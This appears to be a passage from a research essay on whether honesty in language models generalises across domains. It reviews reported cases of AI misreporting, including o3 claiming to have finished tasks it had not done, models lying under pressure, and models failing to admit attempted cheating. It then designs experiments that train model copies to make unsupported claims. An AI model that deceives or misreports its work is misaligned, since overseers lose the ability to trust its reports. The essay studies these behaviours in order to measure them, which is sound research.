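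A second case concerns what models say about themselves. Developers often train models to deny having preferences or experiences. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured such denials in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model named a creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then described what doing so had been like. Models that denied having preferences at the start denied inner experience at the end in 52 to 63 percent of conversations, compared with 10 to 16 percent for the rest.

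This consistency is limited and covers only one subject. Of the 31 models that gave denials in more than a quarter of conversations in at least one stage, only seven did so in both. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5 percent of the time but denied having experience 85 percent of the time.

DeTure argues that a model trained to misreport its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. The study didn't test this directly and leaves that to future work. DeTure infers it from research on emergent misalignment, including Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment and Hu and colleagues' finding about small amounts of bad data. Those experiments trained models on flawed code and wrong answers, and training a model to give a standard disclaimer may have quite different effects.

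It's also unclear whether the denials are dishonest. Nobody knows whether these models have experiences, and DeTure says the benchmark measures whether a model's self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate. A model may sincerely represent itself as having no preferences and still name a writing prompt when someone asks for one. The denials would show truth-indifference only if the model gave them regardless of what it represented about itself, and the study didn't measure that.

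The models with the fewest denials don't stand out as honest on MASK. DeTure found almost no denials in the Llama family, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MASK leaderboard, Llama 3.1 405B scored 61.4, the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.9 and a 2024 version of Mistral Large 47.5, all well below the leading Claude models. This is evidence against a large spillover, but it is weak because it involves only three developers and the versions DeTure tested may not match those on the leaderboard. DeTure also warns that models with less denial training may differ in ability and in how they follow instructions.

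### Whether models defend their falsehoods

Africa and Pfau, who ran the experiments on guessing authors' gender, observe that current models oversell their work but seldom defend the deception when challenged. Casademunt and colleagues mention a typical case, in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done. A person who tells such a lie usually has a reason to keep it up, but a model that made the claim without regard to its truth does not, so backing down when challenged fits truth-indifference better than it fits a planned lie.

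It also fits sycophancy, since a sycophantic model may back down from any claim that a user questions. Challenging the model's true claims as well would help distinguish the two explanations. A sycophantic model would abandon true and false claims alike, while one that consults its beliefs when challenged would withdraw only the false ones.

In a collection of about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, Anthropic describes factual lies in which a model contradicts its earlier answer under pressure and stands by the lie when challenged. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and called it wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, though AISI notes that some may have misunderstood the rules.

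How a model is challenged may affect whether it persists in a falsehood. A MASK prompt that has the model defend an earlier falsehood makes it more likely to persist than a plain question from a user would. Ren and colleagues found that models acknowledged their lies when asked afterwards, so the same model could defend a false claim in its role and admit the lie once the pressure was gone.

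## How to test whether honesty is a single trait

Psychologists asked the same question about children in the 1920s. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one kind of test, they secretly recorded pupils' exam answers, returned the papers with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work, and then checked who had cheated by changing an answer. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) concluded that honesty depended mostly on the situation. The correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20, and some later writers took this as evidence that people have no broad moral traits.

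Later reanalyses gave more support to the idea that honesty is a single trait. In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed the results from the more reliable tests and found a modest general factor, meaning that children who cheated on one test were somewhat more likely than others to cheat on the rest.

Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, measured dishonesty in 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart, using tasks in which lying paid but didn't incriminate the liar. They found "notable consistency", according to Boing Boing's *study shows cheaters gonna cheat dishonesty is a personality trait after all* (2025). But their tasks were all similar in structure, while Hartshorne and May's ranged from exams to theft. Both results could be right if people are consistent across similar situations and less so across different ones. If a model with the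 same pattern learned to oversell phones, it would oversell laptops too, but it might still give honest medical advice.

### Why weak correlations don't refute a trait

The simplest model of a single trait says that each test score is partly honesty and partly everything else:

*x<sub>i</sub>* = λ<sub>*i*</sub>*h* + *e<sub>i</sub>*

Here *h* is a person's honesty, λ<sub>*i*</sub> (the loading) is how strongly test *i* reflects it, and *e<sub>i</sub>* covers luck and anything specific to that test. If *h* and the scores all have a standard deviation of 1, and the *e* terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests that each load 0.5 on honesty therefore correlate at 0.25, slightly more than Hartshorne and May found. One score accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other, even though the same trait influences both.

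Adding tests together makes the trait much easier to see, because the peculiarities of the separate tests tend to cancel. For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, the reliability of the total is

reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 16 tests and an *r* of 0.25 between pairs of tests, honesty accounts for 4 ÷ 4.75, or about 84 percent, of the variation in the total score if the statistical model is right. It accounts for only 25 percent of the variation in a single test's score. Weak correlations between pairs of tests therefore don't rule out a single trait.

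A reliable total score doesn't establish a single trait either. Suppose there are two unrelated traits with eight tests each, and that tests of the same trait correlate at 0.5 and tests of different traits at zero. The average correlation over all 120 pairs is then 0.23, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.83, both almost the same as before. The cases differ in the table of correlations, which has 0.25 everywhere in the earlier case and two blocks of 0.5 surrounded by zeros in this one.

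### Why comparing released models isn't enough

The next step would be to make such a table for language models, but too few of them are independent. If 27 models from five families provide about as much information as 8 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.25 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.55 to 0.81. A study would need roughly 120 unrelated models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small.

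Testing more models wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that a correlation across models doesn't show what training one of them would do. Even if flattery leads to lying or the reverse, the two could be uncorrelated across released models if developers usually notice the spillover and correct it before release. Researchers can get around this by starting with identical copies of a model and changing one thing, which psychologists can't do with people.

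### Training in one domain and testing in all of them

Suppose researchers use reinforcement learning to train four copies of the same model, each for a different job: selling phones, selling houses, advising on medicines or tutoring in history. They reward each copy when a simulated customer, patient or pupil is satisfied. The simulated person can't see the facts, so an unsupported claim can earn as much reward as a supported one.

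Each copy needs a matched control. One way to build it is to keep the questions, the training method and the number of steps the same but let the simulated person see the facts before giving a rating. The control then learns to be pleasant and persuasive about the same subject, and unsupported claims no longer pay. The researchers test every copy and every control in all four jobs and fill in a matrix:

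*T<sub>ij</sub>* = unsupported claims in job *j* by the copy trained in job *i* − the same for its control

The numbers below are invented. They show, in percentage points, what the matrix might look like under each of the three possible answers.

| If honesty is | Copy trained on | Phones | Houses | Medicines | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local to each domain | Phones | 50 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
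| | Houses | 1 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| | Medicines | 0 | 1 | 52 | 2 |
| | History | 2 | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| Several linked habits | Phones | 50 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| | Houses | 28 | 48 | 2 | 4 |
| | Medicines | 4 | 3 | 52 | 25 |
| | History | 1 | 2 | 27 | 49 |
| A single trait | Phones | 50 | 33 | 31 | 29 |
| | Houses | 32 | 48 | 30 | 31 |
| | Medicines | 30 | 29 | 52 | 33 |
| | History | 31 | 30 | 32 | 49 |

The numbers on the diagonal are about the same in all three cases, so we can only tell the cases apart by the other cells. In the middle case, a model trained to oversell phones also oversells houses, and one trained to mislead patients also misleads pupils, but there is almost no transfer between selling and advising. The average change outside the training job is 11 points. A weak single trait that raised every other cell by 11 points would give the same average. A single transfer ratio from one trained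 model, such as those for the shopping assistant, therefore can't distinguish these two possibilities.

There is a stricter check. If one trait carries all the spread, each cell off the diagonal should be roughly the product of two numbers, *a<sub>i</sub>* for how far training in job *i* moves the trait and *b<sub>j</sub>* for how strongly the trait affects answers in job *j*. It follows that

*T*<sub>12</sub> × *T*<sub>34</sub> = *T*<sub>14</sub> × *T*<sub>32</sub>

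because both sides contain the same four factors. In the single-trait matrix, the products are 33 × 33 = 1,089 and 29 × 29 = 841, which is close enough to equal given errors of a few points. In the linked-habits matrix, they are 30 × 25 = 750 and 2 × 3 = 6.

A matrix like this can also show that training in one domain affects another more than the reverse, which correlations can't show because they are symmetric. Misleading a patient is arguably stronger evidence of bad character than overselling a phone. If training works by changing the character a model portrays, the copy trained on medicine might also become dishonest when selling phones, while the copy trained on phone sales stayed honest about medicines.

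### What to score

Counting false statements wouldn't be enough, because a model may believe the false things it says. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, for example, may have come to believe some of their own inventions. The researchers should therefore measure each copy's beliefs before and after training by asking neutral questions in a fresh conversation. If they also use probes, they should fit new ones after training, because an old probe may have tracked what the model was about to say rather than what it believed. The test should include some facts given in the prompt and others the model has to remember.

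Each scenario should come in three versions: the convenient claim is true, it is false, or the model has no information about it. A model that has learned to say whatever pleases people will make the claim at similar rates in all three, while one that has learned to deceive deliberately will still treat them differently. It also helps to vary what the customer hopes to hear. For example, someone who works in a secure building may want a phone without a camera. When asked whether the phone has one, a model that has learned only to please will say "no" regardless of the table, while one that has merely learned to favor the word "yes" will say "yes" and lose the sale. Shi and colleagues list this kind of comparison, in which only the incentive changes, among the main ways to detect strategic deception.

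The researchers would then keep five scores apart.

| Score | Test | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | A fact the model demonstrably believes, with a reason to deny it | The model asserts the opposite |
| Paltering | An unwelcome fact that the model could talk around | Every statement is true, but a reader who sees only the reply draws a false conclusion |
| Sycophancy | The same question with a right opinion, a wrong opinion or none from the user | The answer moves with the opinion |
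| Invention | A question the model has no means of answering | The model gives a definite answer |
| Malice | Open questions unrelated to truth | The reply is hostile or harmful |

Paltering is the hardest of these to score, and existing tests offer little help. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that only 18 percent test for omissions. They suggest adding two tests to every factual one, the first to check whether the model mentioned all the relevant facts and the second to check whether its framing would mislead. Asking readers what they concluded is a fairly direct way to test the framing, but careless readers will draw some false conclusions even from honest replies, so the rate of false conclusions needs to be compared with the control's here as well.

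With five scores, the matrix can show a mixed result. A model that learns to make things up about phones might start doing so on every other subject, while lying only as often as before. Truth-indifference would then be general across subjects but separate from lying, and a single honesty score would hide that separation.

### Ruling out other explanations

The most important control is a closely matched comparison model, and a loosely matched one can mislead badly. Domingues and colleagues had closely matched controls for every dataset except insecure code, where the control was secure code that shared fewer than 5 percent of its prompts with the insecure data. When they trained Ministral-3-14B on this secure code, its average shift toward bad behavior was 0.275, while no other control in the study exceeded 0.090. Without a better match, nobody can tell how much of the damage from training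 that model on insecure code came from the code being insecure.

Answers also need to match in length and style. In *An Emergent Mirage*, most of an apparent recovery disappeared once the good and bad answers were equally long. Matching style is harder after persuasion training, which teaches enthusiasm among other things. The researchers could have another model reduce each reply to its bare claims before a judge sees it, so that the judge can't mistake warmth for dishonesty. To detect paltering, the judge would still need the full reply, because paltering misleads through the way it frames true claims.

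A model that has become less able can look less honest. Across Domingues and colleagues' eight models, training on wrong legal answers lowered scores on a general multiple-choice test by an average of 10.6 points, and training on wrong mathematics lowered scores on school mathematics by 22.6 points. One remedy is to score lying only on facts that both the copy and its control still get right when asked neutrally. The researchers should also report the score on all the facts, because those the models still get right after training may be unusually easy.

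Refusals can distort lie rates. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 100 replies and tells the truth in the other 80. Training then makes it refuse half of the questions it used to answer truthfully and changes nothing else. If refusals are excluded, its lie rate rises from 20 to 33 percent (20 of 60 answers), even though it tells no new lies. If refusals are counted as honest, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Reporting the shares of lies, honest answers and refusals separately avoids both problems.

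Using several judge models is better than using one, but they may make the same mistakes. Domingues and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which agreed with each other at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with human labels averaged about 0.6, and for deception it was only 0.36 and 0.44. Those figures are rough because they come from one person's labels of about 22 replies per behavior. Still, a few hundred more human labels for deception would probably help more than a third judge model.

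Repeating each training run with different random seeds is expensive and hard to avoid. If repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of σ, and the researchers train *s* copies and *s* controls, the standard error of a cell is

√(2σ² ÷ *s*)

Suppose σ is 5 points. With one run of each, the standard error is 7.1, so a spread of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 3.2, and 8 points becomes fairly convincing. Four jobs would then take 40 training runs, which is practical for a small model.

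Finally, the tests should range from tasks close to the training to tasks far from it. For the copy trained to sell phones, these could be selling laptops, selling houses, persuading a patient to exercise, and answering a plain question about medicines. A steady decline in failures would suggest a habit that weakens as tasks become less similar to the training, while a single trait would produce a plateau. The tests should vary subject and format separately, because Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data. The same medical question should appear once as a plain query and once in the format of a shop conversation. A copy that fails only in the shop format has learned a behavior that carries over to new subjects but depends on the format.

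### Changing one part and checking the rest

Even a matrix with the single-trait pattern wouldn't prove that honesty is a single trait, since training might damage several separate mechanisms at once. The researchers could test for this by removing one internal direction. They would give the phone copies and their controls the same text, average the difference in their activations, and use the result as a candidate "overselling" direction. They would then remove that direction from the medicine copies while those copies answer questions. On the single-trait view, this should make the medicine copies more honest about medicines, even though the direction came from the phone copies, whereas on the local view, removing the direction should make only the phone copies more honest.

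The test needs to compare the direction with random directions of the same size, and also to remove it from the controls. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering, for example, helped the original model almost as much as the fine-tuned one, so the test should measure how much more the intervention helps the trained copy than its control.

A direction could also make the model seem honest again by making it hesitant about everything. The researchers can check for this with the scenarios in which the convenient claim is true, since a successful repair should reduce unsupported claims and leave true ones alone. Passing this test in all four jobs would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism, but failing it wouldn't rule out a single trait, because the mechanism may not be a single direction.

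Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each rival explanation of emergent misalignment comes from different models, data and code, so nobody can test the explanations against one another. Running all of these interventions on the same 40 copies would remove that obstacle.

Reverse training needs fewer resources and no access to activations. The researchers take the phone copy, train it on honest answers about medicines only, and score it again in every job. If honesty is one trait, the phone copy should stop overselling phones. Further training on any data might also weaken the habit, so as a control, the researchers should train another phone copy on the same number of medical examples with answers that are neither honest nor dishonest, such as explanations of how to read a label aloud or store a bottle.

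Training that restores honesty may not generalize across domains in the same way as training that damages it. Training on correct health advice removed most of the broad misalignment in Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model but less of its insecure coding. In the matrix, a similar result would be a copy that becomes honest everywhere except in the job it was first trained for.

### The nearest existing tool

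Domingues and colleagues' EMERGE benchmark already does a good part of this. It has 3,202 test questions, about 400 for each of eight behaviors: deception, hallucination, sycophancy, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content and help with weapons of mass destruction. Besides the matched controls, it tracks ability, coherence and refusals separately.

The controls mattered most for deception. On average, bad training data shifted deception by 0.429 of the available room, while the sound data used as controls shifted it by −0.114, making models somewhat less deceptive. The gap of 0.543 was more than twice as large as for any other behavior, compared with 0.225 for hallucination and 0.126 for sycophancy.

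Domingues and colleagues also asked how many separate dimensions the eight behaviors have. They looked for patterns in how the behaviors changed together across 104 combinations of model and dataset. One pattern, in which all eight rise together, accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation. Another, which was mostly deception, accounted for 9.8 percent. They summarize the spread with an effective number of dimensions:

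effective dimensions = 1 ÷ Σ *v<sub>k</sub>*²

where *v<sub>k</sub>* is the share of variation belonging to pattern *k*. If one pattern explained everything, the result would be 1, and eight equal patterns would give 8. The actual figure was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the labels.

This result seems to strongly support a single trait with deception partly separate, but it may instead reflect how much fine-tuning changed each model overall. Before the analysis, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average, leaving only the differences in how the eight models responded to the same data. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. If fine-tuning simply changes some models more than others, all eight behaviors will rise and fall together across models even if they are separate habits. Domingues and colleagues describe the main pattern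 as a measure of "how much" a model changed. Subtracting each model's average as well would show whether anything like a trait is left.

A single label can cover behaviors that training affects differently. The sycophancy score, for example, combines three tests. Bad training data made models more likely to tailor political answers to the user (a shift of 0.248) and to accept a user's wrong answer (0.125), but it hardly affected whether they abandoned a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005).

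EMERGE has important gaps as a test of truth-indifference. Its deception questions come from MASK, but it omits MASK's step of measuring what the model believes. It compares replies with a supplied fact instead, so an honest error about a well-known fact can count as deception. It also has no test for paltering. All the training was by imitation, and none of the 13 datasets rewards persuasion.

The study also leaves out the two comparisons that would be most useful here, which are whether models trained to flatter also began to invent facts, and the reverse. To keep tests unrelated to training, EMERGE removes every question on a subject that appears even once in the training data, and it drops a behavior if fewer than 100 questions remain. The sycophancy and hallucination datasets cover so many subjects that too few questions remained. Training on flattery about one narrow subject would leave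 enough questions to test for invented facts, and EMERGE accepts new datasets without changes to its code.
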